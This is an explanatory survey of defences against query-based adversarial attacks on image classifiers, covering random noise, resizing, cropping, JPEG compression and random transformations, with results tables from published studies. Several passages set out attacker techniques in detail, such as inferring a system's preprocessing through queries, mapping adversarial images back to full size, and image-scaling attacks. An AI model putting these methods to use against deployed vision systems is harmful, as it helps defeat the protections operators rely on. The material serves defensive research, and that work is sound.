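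For a fair comparison, both kinds of noise were set to lower clean accuracy by about the same amount. After 10,000 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, VGG19 kept 58.4% accuracy with internal noise and 27.1% with input noise. The advantage of internal noise was much smaller on ImageNet. With a clean accuracy loss of about two percentage points, VGG19 kept 22.2% accuracy with internal noise and 17.8% with input noise, and ResNet-50 kept 41.5% and 39.8%, respectively.

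The gradient ratio is an unreliable way to choose the layer. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise of a fixed strength to one layer of VGG19 at a time, layer 12 had the largest gradient and the highest accuracy under Square Attack, 63.0%. But layer 15 had the second-largest gradient and the lowest accuracy of the four layers they tested, 50.6%.

Averaging works against internal noise too. With ten repeats and 10,000 queries, Square Attack cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 VGG19 from 58.4% to 23.1%, compared with the 3.2% that remained with input noise. Adversarial training helped here as well. On ResNet-20 with 1,000 queries, Square Attack left 37.6% accuracy with internal noise alone, 32.5% with adversarial training alone and 77.8% with both.

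### Random noise in the 2026 comparisons

Two papers from 2026 use Random Noise Defense as a baseline for newer methods. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on three ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They used 1,000 images that each undefended network classified correctly, so the accuracies below begin at 100%.

| Network | Attacked, no noise | Noise 0.01, no attack | Noise 0.01, attacked | Noise 0.02, no attack | Noise 0.02, attacked |
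|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 95.8% | 53.3% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 97.7% | 49.8% | 95.7% | 53.8% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 98.6% | 71.3% | 97.5% | 73.0% |

Doubling the noise raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 7 points and lowered accuracy without an attack by 1 to 2 points. Fu and colleagues also tried three modified versions of Square Attack. One accepted worse candidates half the time, one accepted them by a simulated-annealing rule, and one switched between lowering and raising the margin whenever it got stuck. Against random noise, these did no better than the standard attack, apart from a difference of 0.2 points in one case. This is not surprising, because none of them reduces the noise in the scores.

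Javeri and colleagues used noise of 0.01 and 1,000 queries, and they tried more attacks. These are the success rates on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Attack | No noise | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.7% | 11.6% |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 24.9% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| BruSLeAttack, ℓ0 | 79.8% | 82.9% |

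The protection depends heavily on the attack. Noise didn't hinder BruSLeAttack, which replaces a limited number of pixels outright instead of changing many slightly. Against the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack, noise protected fewer than one picture in five. The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 were similar, with Square Attack succeeding on 83.5% of pictures and Bandits on 45.6%. Noise worked better on ViT-B/16, a transformer, where it cut the success rate of the ℓ∞ version of Bandits from 76.5% to 25.1%.

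The two papers disagree about how well noise works against Square Attack. Fu and colleagues found that a WideResNet-50 kept 46.4% accuracy after 2,500 queries, while Javeri and colleagues report that the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 83.5% of images with only 1,000 queries. The papers tested different networks, and they may also have counted success differently, since a network with added noise can classify the same image correctly on one query and incorrectly on the next.

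Neither paper tests random noise against averaging. Fu and colleagues don't use averaging in their main experiments. Javeri and colleagues average over ten repeats when attacking three defences that change the scores, but not when attacking input noise. Both sets of results therefore probably overstate how well the noise works, at least against Square Attack under an ℓ∞ limit. In that setting, averaging over ten repeats lowered the accuracy of Nguyen and colleagues' VGG19 from 27.1% to 3.2% for the same number of queries.

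## Fixed resizing, cropping and JPEG compression

Resizing, cropping and JPEG compression change a given picture in the same way every time, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same scores and has no randomness to average away. These transformations hinder the attacker by discarding information. Many different pictures turn into the same processed picture, and if the processing erases a change, the attacker learns nothing from the query that tested it. Most image systems already resize and crop their inputs because the network accepts only one size, so their operators get whatever protection this gives without adding anything.

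### The early proposals

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations as defences on ImageNet. Two are forms of rounding. One reduces every colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels, and the other is JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100. The third averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops. The fourth, total variance minimisation, keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them. The fifth, image quilting, replaces every small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches.

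With a network retrained on transformed pictures, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks. The paper calls this a black-box test, but the attacker sent no queries. The adversarial pictures were made beforehand with a white-box attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, then given to the defended network to classify. In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network but didn't know about the transformation. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences in that test, while networks with the other three transformations classified up to half of the adversarial pictures correctly.

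Guo, Rana and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable. Making it non-differentiable doesn't help against a score-based attacker, and they didn't test an attacker who sends every trial image through the transformation and observes the output.

### What an unaware attacker wastes

If a system crops a 256 by 256 picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels, the network never receives the outer 23% of the pixels. An attacker who doesn't know about the crop changes those pixels along with the rest. If a share k of the pixels reaches the network, an evenly spread change with ℓ2 length D has a length of only √k·D on those pixels. The attacker therefore needs a change 1/√k times as long to get the same effect as without the crop. For this crop, 1/√k is 256/224 ≈ 1.14, so the change must be about 14% longer.

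Shrinking a large picture wastes far more. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the crudest method, keeps some pixels and drops the others. Shrinking from 1024 by 1024 to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 21, so the factor is 1024/224 = 4.57.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) measured these losses for label-only attacks. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 5,000 queries per picture, and recorded the mean ℓ2 distance between the original and adversarial pictures, where a smaller distance means a better attack. Their strongest untargeted attack was HopSkipJump, in which the attacker works back from a misclassified picture to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The attacker then tests random directions there to see which lead to a wrong class, and averages the results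 to get a rough gradient for the next move.

With no transformation, HopSkipJump found adversarial pictures at a mean distance of 3.6. The crop raised this to 4.2, and nearest-neighbour resizing raised it to 16.5, which is 4.6 times the original distance and almost exactly the factor expected from the wasted pixels. The figure of 16.5 comes from an attack that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned for the purpose. The loss of up to seven times given in the paper's abstract is for an attack with its default settings, which found adversarial pictures only at a distance of 28.5.

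However, the 4.6-fold loss depends on how distance is measured. The large picture has 21 times as many colour values as the small one, so a distance of 16.5 in the large picture and 3.6 in the small one both correspond to a typical change of about 0.009 per value. The unaware attacker makes no bigger change to each pixel than in the small picture, but changes about twenty times as many pixels as necessary. The extra changes make the attack much harder to fit within an ℓ2 budget, but no harder to fit within an ℓ∞ budget.

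More queries don't make up for the wasted ones. Sitawarin and colleagues gave QEBA, a label-only attack that uses smooth probes, up to 50,000 queries per picture. Its distance from the original picture levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and without knowing the transformation it never got as close as an attacker who did.

JPEG compression discards information by rounding. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a whole number of steps, with larger steps for most of the fine patterns. At quality 75, the standard steps for brightness range from 5 to 61, for pixel values from 0 to 255. According to *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018), the loss of fine detail is the main reason compression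 undoes finished adversarial pictures.

JPEG compression also spoils small probes. Adding independent random numbers with a typical size of 0.001, a common probe size for NES, to a greyscale picture shifts the strength of each wave pattern by about a quarter of a unit on the 0–255 scale. Even where the rounding step is only 5, the rounded strength has about a 4% chance of changing, and for the coarsest steps the chance is well under 1%. When a strength does change, it jumps by a whole step. The scores therefore miss most of the probe and greatly exaggerate the rest.

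### Identifying the transformation

An attacker who knows which changes to an image the transformation removes can stop making them. Sitawarin and colleagues identify the transformation by guessing one and checking the guess using two images, one on each side of the decision boundary.

The attacker starts with two pictures that the system classifies differently, such as a cat and a dog, and mixes them by taking each pixel at random from one or the other. If the system classifies the mixture as a cat, the mixture replaces the cat picture, and if as a dog, it replaces the dog picture. Each round roughly halves the number of pixels in which the two pictures differ. Once they differ in only one colour value, the attacker halves that difference in the same way until it is one level out of 255. The whole process takes about 40 queries. The system still classifies one picture as a cat and the other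 as a dog, but almost any further change will push both to the same side of the boundary.

The attacker then guesses the preprocessing, for example that the system shrinks pictures to 224 by 224 with nearest-neighbour resizing. They make many small random changes to the cat picture and run the guessed operation on their own computer, keeping only the changes that leave the shrunken version unchanged. They do the same to the dog picture and submit both. If the guess is right, the network receives the same two inputs as before and again answers "cat" and "dog". If it is wrong, some of the changes reach the network, and at least one answer will probably change.

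A wrong guess can pass a trial by luck. If it fails each trial with probability p, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, seven trials bring this probability below 1%, the threshold Sitawarin and colleagues chose.

A guess can also pass when it is only partly right. If the system keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels and the attacker guesses 240 by 240, changes outside the larger square are also outside the smaller one, so the output stays the same. Cropping guesses that are too large therefore pass and those that are too small fail, so the attacker can find the size by binary search.

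To test the method, Sitawarin and colleagues picked models at random from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and usually publishes their input processing, so they could check the answers. These are the average numbers of queries, from ten models in each experiment:

| What the attacker had to find | Queries |
|---|---|
| Size of a central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality, between 50 and 100 | 70 |
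| Size and method of a resize, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Size and method of a resize, common sizes only | 49 |

The query count for an arbitrary resize varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543, because the attacker has to try the possible sizes one by one. The attacker only has to do this search once per system, so in an attack on a thousand pictures, 632 queries add less than one query per picture. An attacker who averages away noise, by contrast, needs extra queries at every step of every attack.

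If the system applies several transformations in a row, the attacker can identify them in order, treating the later ones as part of the network. But the method can only confirm transformations on the attacker's list, so an operator who invented an unusual one and kept it secret could resist this particular procedure for longer.

### Searching in the processed space

An attacker who has found that the system resizes pictures to 224 by 224 can shrink the picture to that size before submitting it. The system's own resizing then has no effect, and every pixel the attacker changes reaches the network. Any attack, label-only or score-based, can run on this small picture as if there were no transformation. Once the attack has found a small adversarial picture, the attacker still needs a full-size one that shrinks to it and stays as close as possible to the original.

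For resizing this last step has an exact solution, because each pixel of the small picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the large one. If x is the large picture, written as a list of numbers, and s the small one, then s = Mx, where each row of the matrix M contains the weights for one small pixel. Let s* be the small adversarial picture. Many large pictures shrink to s*, and the one closest to x in ℓ2 distance is

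x* = x + M⁺(s* − s), with M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, turns the change in the small picture into the shortest change in the large picture that produces it.

Sitawarin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of four pixels that shrinks to a single one, and a classifier that calls this pixel dark below 0.5 and light above. Say the small pixel has the value 0.2, so that it must rise by 0.3. How the attacker should change the four large pixels depends on the weights:

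| Weights of the four pixels | Shortest change | ℓ2 length | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (nearest neighbour) | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| ½, ¼, ¼, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, MMᵀ is the sum of the squared weights, ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. Dividing the weights by 3/8 gives M⁺ = (4/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), and multiplying by 0.3 gives the change in the table. As a check, ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.3. With nearest-neighbour resizing, an unaware attacker who raised all four pixels by 0.3 would make a change of length 0.60, when 0.30 is enough.

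In the full-size experiment, HopSkipJump's mean distance fell from 16.5 to 3.7 when the attacker knew about the nearest-neighbour resize from 1024 to 224, almost the same as the 3.6 it reached with no transformation. Against bicubic and bilinear resizing, which blend several pixels into one, the aware attacker reached 4.5 and 6.0. It still does slightly worse than with no transformation because the change has to cover more pixels, as in the last two rows of the table.

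The shortcut works less well when the picture hardly shrinks. For bilinear resizing from 256 to 224, the aware attack reached 6.1, worse than the unaware attack's 5.1. The aware attack searched for the nearest adversarial picture at the small size, which need not correspond to the nearest one at full size.

### Image-scaling attacks

The same weakness allows a cruder attack that doesn't depend on the network. If only one pixel in 21 affects the shrunken picture, an attacker can overwrite just those pixels, so that what looks like a cat at full size shrinks to a picture of a dog. This is called an image-scaling attack, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to scaling algorithms that don't give all pixels equal weight. Even a network with perfect resistance to adversarial examples would be fooled, because the input it receives is a picture of a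 dog. The paper adds that an attacker can work out the scaling set-up through queries.

The solution is to average over whole areas when shrinking an image, so that every pixel affects the result. Antialiasing does this, and in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), switching it on removed the threat completely but reduced performance by a couple of per cent.

But averaging doesn't protect the network from ordinary adversarial changes. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) built a label-only attack that accounts for the scaling algorithm, any defence added to it and the network behind it. They found that most scaling defences were ineffective against it, and also demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

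### Rounding and JPEG

The attacker can't avoid a rounding step by searching in the processed space, because rounding permits only discrete values there, with nothing between them to try. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore search in the original space and correct each probe for the rounding.

The attacker adds a random probe u of size α to the picture x, applies the transformation t on their own computer and submits the result. The system applies t again, but this changes nothing because the picture is already rounded. The attacker then attributes the system's answer to t(x + αu) − t(x), the change that remains after the transformation, instead of to u. Averaging over many probes gives a gradient for the processed picture. To convert this into changes to the original picture, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of JPEG that has a usable slope.

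At the end the attacker looks for a picture z that is close to the original and whose processed version is close to the adversarial one, s*. This means minimising

‖z − x‖² + λ‖t(z) − s*‖²

A larger λ puts more weight on matching s*, so the attacker wants the smallest λ that still fools the system. Finding it takes about ten queries.

The table shows the mean distances from both methods. The aware figures for cropping and resizing come from the search on the small picture, and those for rounding and JPEG come from the corrected probes.

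| Transformation | HopSkipJump, untargeted: unaware | Aware | QEBA, targeted: unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bicubic resize, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 23.8 |
| Bilinear resize, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
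| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |

Even 8-bit rounding, which every common image format involves, hindered the unaware attacker somewhat. JPEG at quality 60 raised the unaware HopSkipJump distance from 3.6 to 9.2, but an attacker who knew about the compression needed only 1.5, less than half the undefended distance. The aware attacker also did better as compression got stronger. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain this, but compression may by itself move some pictures closer to the decision boundary, or across it. In the targeted attacks with QEBA, however, the aware attacker's distance stayed slightly above the undefended one.

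An attacker who knows the transformation can still do poorly with the wrong step size. With default settings, the aware HopSkipJump attack on JPEG at quality 60 reached only 22.2, much worse than a well-tuned unaware attack, but tuning the aware attack improved its result fifteenfold.

Real systems often chain several steps, and the aware attacker gained less against such chains than against single steps. For a resize from 1024 to 256, a crop to 224 and JPEG at quality 60, targeted QEBA needed a mean distance of 283.1 when unaware of the preprocessing and 153.7 when aware of it. With 8-bit rounding in place of JPEG, the figures were 122.4 and 97.9. An ordinary resize, crop and rounding may therefore protect better against an aware attacker than the results for single steps suggest, at least in targeted attacks.

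### Neural compression

The most effective fixed transformation was compression by a neural network, which encodes a picture as a short list of numbers and reconstructs an approximation from it. Against one such compressor, the unaware version of HopSkipJump reached a mean distance of 25.1 and the aware version reached 15.8, so the aware attack recovered only part of the loss. The size of the full loss is unclear because these runs used 256 by 256 pictures, and there is no undefended figure for that size. The undefended figure of 3.6 comes from pictures of a slightly different size, but that difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap between 3.6 and 15.8.

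Knowing the compressor barely helped the attacker in the targeted QEBA attack, where the distance was 78.6 without that knowledge and 75.8 with it. This is probably because the attacker's corrected probes rely on the system leaving an already processed picture unchanged, and a second pass through a neural compressor changes it again.

Other neural compressors did worse. For one of them, knowing the transformation let attackers cut the untargeted distance from 32.7 to 6.6. Against SwinIR, a denoising network, the distance fell from 24.4 to 10.5. Neural compression seems to be a real obstacle for label-only attackers with 5,000 queries, but its strength depends on the compressor, and the operator has to run a second network on every input.

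### With scores instead of labels

Sitawarin and colleagues used only label-only attacks. Scores should make much of their method easier, starting with identifying the transformation. A label-only attacker needs a pair of pictures at the decision boundary, because most changes elsewhere leave the predicted class the same. An attacker who sees scores can change any picture in ways that the guessed transformation would erase, then compare the scores before and after. They will match exactly if the guess is right, and at least one will almost certainly change if it is wrong. After one query for the original picture, each guess takes one more. Binary search would find a crop size between 1 and 256 pixels in about eight queries, compared with 52 using labels alone. The saving would be smaller for an arbitrary resize, because the attacker would still have to work through the list of sizes.

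Searching at the network's own input size works with any attack, so it carries over directly. How much an unaware attacker loses depends on the attack and the budget.

Suppose NES is used against a model that shrinks pictures from 1024 to 224 pixels a side by nearest-neighbour resizing. With m probes and d colour values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + d)). The larger picture has 21 times as many values, which lowers the similarity by a factor of about 4.6, so under an ℓ2 budget the attacker loses about as much as the label-only attackers did. But almost all the error is in pixels that the resizing discards, and the estimate for the remaining pixels is exactly as good as it would be on the small picture. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value has its own limit, so changing the discarded pixels doesn't reduce how much the others can change, and NES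 should work as well as it would without the resize.

The same goes for Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget. Any window at least five pixels wide contains pixels that survive, and the attack shifts them by the full amount. The basic version of SimBA fares much worse. About 20 out of every 21 colour values it tries are in discarded pixels, and it spends two queries on each. With 10,000 queries, it could test only about 240 values in surviving pixels. It rejects the useless steps, so they don't add to the perturbation.

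An ℓ∞ budget also makes it easy to map the result back to full size. In the four-pixel example, the attacker can raise all four pixels by 0.3, and the small pixel rises by 0.3 for any weights that add up to one. No pixel changes by more than it would have in the small picture, so an aware attacker with an ℓ∞ budget should lose essentially nothing to the resize when a large picture shrinks a lot.

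Direct tests of these predictions seem scarce, perhaps because experimenters usually resize the pictures before the attack begins. For example, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, first resized every picture to 299 by 299 pixels. Such tests let the attacker work directly on the resized pictures, which Sitawarin and colleagues' attacker needs extra work to do.

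### Score-based attacks on JPEG

A few studies have tested JPEG directly, most of them several years ago. The most informative is by Yang and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on an Inception v3 network with and without JPEG compression. They allowed 10,000 queries and a generous ℓ2 distance of 16.37, or about 0.03 per colour value. They did not adapt any of the attacks to the compression. The attacks included RGF, which estimates gradients much as NES does, and a version of SimBA that changes smooth patches instead of single pixels.

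| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, JPEG | Average queries, no defence | Average queries, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 88.2% | 14.9% | 1,726 | 2,331 |
| Subspace Attack | 96.6% | 46.7% | 1,636 | 2,073 |
| RGF | 97.7% | 74.4% | 1,314 | 847 |
| Bandits | 97.7% | 95.8% | 836 | 1,087 |
| SimBA, smooth patches | 97.8% | 96.0% | 875 | 763 |
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 98.8% | 352 | 342 |

JPEG nearly stopped NES but made no real difference to Square Attack. This fits the way JPEG works, since it rounds away fine detail such as the tiny, independent values NES adds to neighbouring pixels. Bandits uses tiles, this version of SimBA uses smooth patches and Square Attack uses solid squares, all of which survive compression. Yang and colleagues ran the official code for each attack, and NES would probably have done better with larger or smoother probes.

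A substitute model can help in a similar way. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) combined RGF with the gradient of a substitute network. They smoothed this gradient because smoothed gradients work better against defended models. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a version of this attack succeeded on 94.8% of pictures despite JPEG compression, about 20 percentage points more than plain RGF.

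*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) isolated the effect of smoothness, although with a label-only attack. It compared two versions of the Boundary Attack, which works back towards the original image in random steps. One version used ordinary random steps, and the other used steps built only from broad wave patterns. Restricting the steps to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, for example, cuts the number of values to search from 150,528 to 2,352. The ordinary attack made no progress against JPEG at quality 75 or against rounding to 3 bits. The smooth version succeeded against both, reaching an average squared change of about 0.001 per value after 30,000 queries.

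The attacker in that experiment didn't need to know which transformation was in place. Broad patterns survive most kinds of compression and blurring, so restricting the search to them gives much of the benefit of a transformation-aware attack. Guo, Frank and Weinberger also built a smooth version of NES, which cut the median number of queries for targeted attacks from 22,389 to 12,444, but they tested it only on an undefended network.

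Their result also counts against an early argument for label-only attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which introduced the Boundary Attack, described such attacks as more robust to simple defences than score-based ones. Against JPEG, however, the ordinary Boundary Attack stalled, while the score-based Square Attack lost half a percentage point.

Evolutionary attacks also use scores: the attacker keeps a population of altered pictures, combines the ones with the best scores and makes random changes to the offspring. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used this method for targeted attacks on Inception v3. With JPEG at quality 75, the attack succeeded on 89% of pictures with a median of 23,822 queries, compared with 100% and 11,081 queries without a defence. It also needed a larger ℓ∞ limit against JPEG, 0.15 instead of 0.05, so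 JPEG hindered it considerably. The success rate of ZOO, an older attack that estimates the gradient one pixel at a time, fell from 18% to zero.

The same paper tested the total variance minimisation of Guo, Rana and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Because that transformation is random, GenAttack averaged 32 outputs for each candidate picture. The attack succeeded 70% of the time, again with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15. The defence also cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 80% to 40%, because the network had not been retrained on transformed pictures.

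JPEG compression barely affected a newer evolutionary attack, described by Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. The attack uses the initial stripes and square windows of Square Attack. With an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.024 on ImageNet, the untargeted version succeeded on 99.5% of pictures both with and without JPEG at quality 70, while the median number of queries rose from 276 to 311. Rounding to 3 bits and smoothing the picture lowered the median to 145 and 144 respectively. Lapid and colleagues allowed up to 84,000 queries per picture, far more than usual, but the medians show that most attacks needed very few.

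The evidence from 2025 is more limited. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), an attack designed to work across different types of network succeeded 65.4% of the time against JPEG compression and 88.3% of the time against a purifier based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The test seems to have applied these defences to finished adversarial images, as Guo, Rana and colleagues did in 2017. An attacker who sent every query through the compression would probably succeed more than 65.4% of the time.

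## Random crops, rotations and combined transformations

Instead of adding noise, an operator can crop, resize or rotate each query by a different amount. A person can still easily recognise the picture, but most of its pixels move. Rotating a 224 by 224 photograph by 10 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about 20 pixels. The same rotation moves them by about 3 pixels in a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture.

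Suppose the operator draws transformation T₁ for the attacker's probe and T₂ for the unchanged picture. The attacker computes f(T₁(x + μu)) − f(T₂(x)), which splits into two parts:

[f(T₁(x)) − f(T₂(x))] + [f(T₁(x + μu)) − f(T₁(x))]

The first bracket is the gap between the margins of two views of the same picture. It does not depend on the probe, and it misleads the attacker much as added noise does. The second bracket is the probe's effect in the one view the operator happened to draw. A pattern that lowers the margin when the picture is rotated by 3 degrees may have no effect at −8 degrees, because its position relative to the network's filters has changed. Light noise causes little of this second problem because it leaves the attacker's altered pixels in place.

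A larger probe can change the score by more than the random choice of view does, but the same probe may lower the margin in one view and raise it in another. By averaging over many draws, the attacker can estimate the average margin over all views. The attacker then needs one change that works in most views, which is harder to find than a change that works in a single fixed view.

### Random resizing and padding

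*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an early defence of this kind. The defence enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining. With the defence added, four ImageNet networks still correctly classified 97.3% to 99.3% of the pictures they had got right without it. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

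In the simplest test, the attacker had access to the network but didn't know about the random layers. A precise white-box attack fooled Inception v3 on every picture when it had no random layers, but with them added, the network classified 96.9% of those pictures correctly. A cruder attack that takes one large step worked better against the random layers, leaving 52.4% classified correctly. Finely fitted changes seem to depend more than coarse ones on the exact position of the pixels.

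Xie and colleagues also tested attacks designed to work against one or several fixed patterns. They thought the strongest possible attack would target all 12,528 patterns at once, but that this would take too much computation. An attacker doesn't need to target them all, because a change that fools the network under a random sample of patterns will probably fool it under most of the others. According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, a white-box attack from 2018 reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over 30 patterns at each of 1,000 steps.

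Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, found that random cropping and rescaling, along with two other randomised defences, held up against attackers with little or partial knowledge but failed against those with full knowledge. More randomness forced the fully informed attackers to use more steps or larger changes.

### Crop-resize and rotation against Square Attack

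Those attackers all had access to the network itself, but in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who sees only scores. They compared random noise with two other transformations. Crop-resize cuts out a window of random size, no smaller than 80% of the picture, and enlarges it to the original dimensions. Rotation turns the picture by a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees.

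The experiments used only adversarially trained networks, most of which had also seen crops and rotations of some kind in training. The attacker ran Square Attack for 10,000 steps with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and averaged 10 or 50 draws at each step, for a total of 100,000 or 500,000 queries per picture. This is far more than in most tests of noise. The system also combined 10 or 50 draws to produce its final answer, taking a majority vote when the defence was crops or rotations and adding up the scores when it was noise.

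Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under attack, in per cent of all test pictures.

| Network and data | Draws averaged | No transformation | Random noise | Crop-resize | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.7 / 32.2 | 87.8 / 53.5 | 88.1 / 53.5 | 88.7 / 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 61.6 / 9.8 | 56.7 / 18.1 | 59.9 / 27.5 | 59.1 / 25.6 |
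| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 36.0 / 14.8 | 40.0 / 16.4 | 37.4 / 15.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 82.7 / 36.1 | 80.9 / 46.1 | 81.6 / 48.4 | 82.2 / 49.8 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.9 / 48.3 | 88.4 / 58.6 | 88.5 / 62.1 | 88.8 / 63.2 |

The transformations lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2.5 points, less than noise did on the same networks. Their advantage over noise under attack was clearest on ImageNet, where the attack's rough failure rate (accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy) was 16% with adversarial training alone, 32% with noise, 43% with rotation and 46% with crop-resize. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, rotation beat noise by only nine pictures in a thousand, and crop-resize matched noise.

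Ali and colleagues also compared five randomised defences on 200 ImageNet images. Accuracy under attack was 31.5% with crop-resize, 29.0% with rotation, 28.0% with Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, 24.5% with noise inside the network and 18.5% with noise on the input. The first three results are too close to rank with so few images.

Holding the transformation constant removed the benefit. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 kept 36.1% accuracy with no transformation, 31.7% with a constant rotation of 5 degrees, 26.6% with a constant rotation of 10 degrees, and 32.3% with a constant crop at 80%. The attacker found a change that worked at the fixed angle or within the fixed crop, and even without an attack the network was slightly worse at recognising the transformed images.

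Voting also made a large difference. When the same ResNet-18 used a single draw instead, its accuracy under attack fell from 49.8% to 39.0% with rotation and from 48.4% to 26.4% with crop-resize. The crop-resize result was worse than using no transformation. On 200 ImageNet images, however, single-draw crop-resize still gave 24.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 10.5% without it.

The study's only adaptive measure was averaging. Ali and colleagues conclude that noise is much more vulnerable than crops and rotations to averaging over 50 draws, but they used different networks for the 10-draw and 50-draw attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra draws. They leave attacks with more than 500 draws, and attacks prepared on a substitute model, to future work.

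They also didn't try a transformation-aware attack. An attacker who knows the range of angles could look for changes that stay nearly the same under a 10-degree rotation, such as broad, smooth patches. Smooth patterns defeated JPEG compression, and they might work here too.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Combining many kinds of transformation gives the attacker more views to deal with. The Barrage of Random Transforms, which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, draws from 25 operations, including JPEG compression, blurring, noise, zooming, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and a swirl that twists part of the picture. For each query, the operator picks several operations and applies them in a random order with random settings. For instance, a Gaussian blur has a random width, and another operation deletes a random share, up to 95%, of the wave patterns that make up the picture.

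*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that choosing k operations out of n in a random order gives n!/(n − k)! sequences. With 25 operations and five draws, that is 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21, or about 6.4 million. With ten draws it is about 12 trillion, before counting the random settings. But the number of sequences overstates the difficulty for the attacker, who can average over a sample of them. The difficulty depends on how much the network's outputs differ between sequences.

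The operations are too severe for a network that wasn't trained on them, so the operator has to retrain it on transformed pictures. Even then, accuracy can fall sharply. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) adapted the Barrage to CIFAR-10 and measured an accuracy of about 48% with ten groups of operations, a drop of more than 40 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, eight groups lowered accuracy by about 21 points, to 72%.

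Mahmood and colleagues tested the Barrage against an attacker who queried the defended system to label training pictures, trained a substitute network on those labels and then attacked the substitute. When the attacker had the full CIFAR-10 training set, every version of the Barrage gained at least 12 points over an undefended network. When the attacker had less data, the versions with one, four or seven groups did about as well as no defence, and the version with ten mostly did worse. The researchers left out score-based attacks, arguing that even slight randomness makes them perform poorly. Square Attack's results against noise, especially with averaging, suggest that they dismissed these attacks too quickly.

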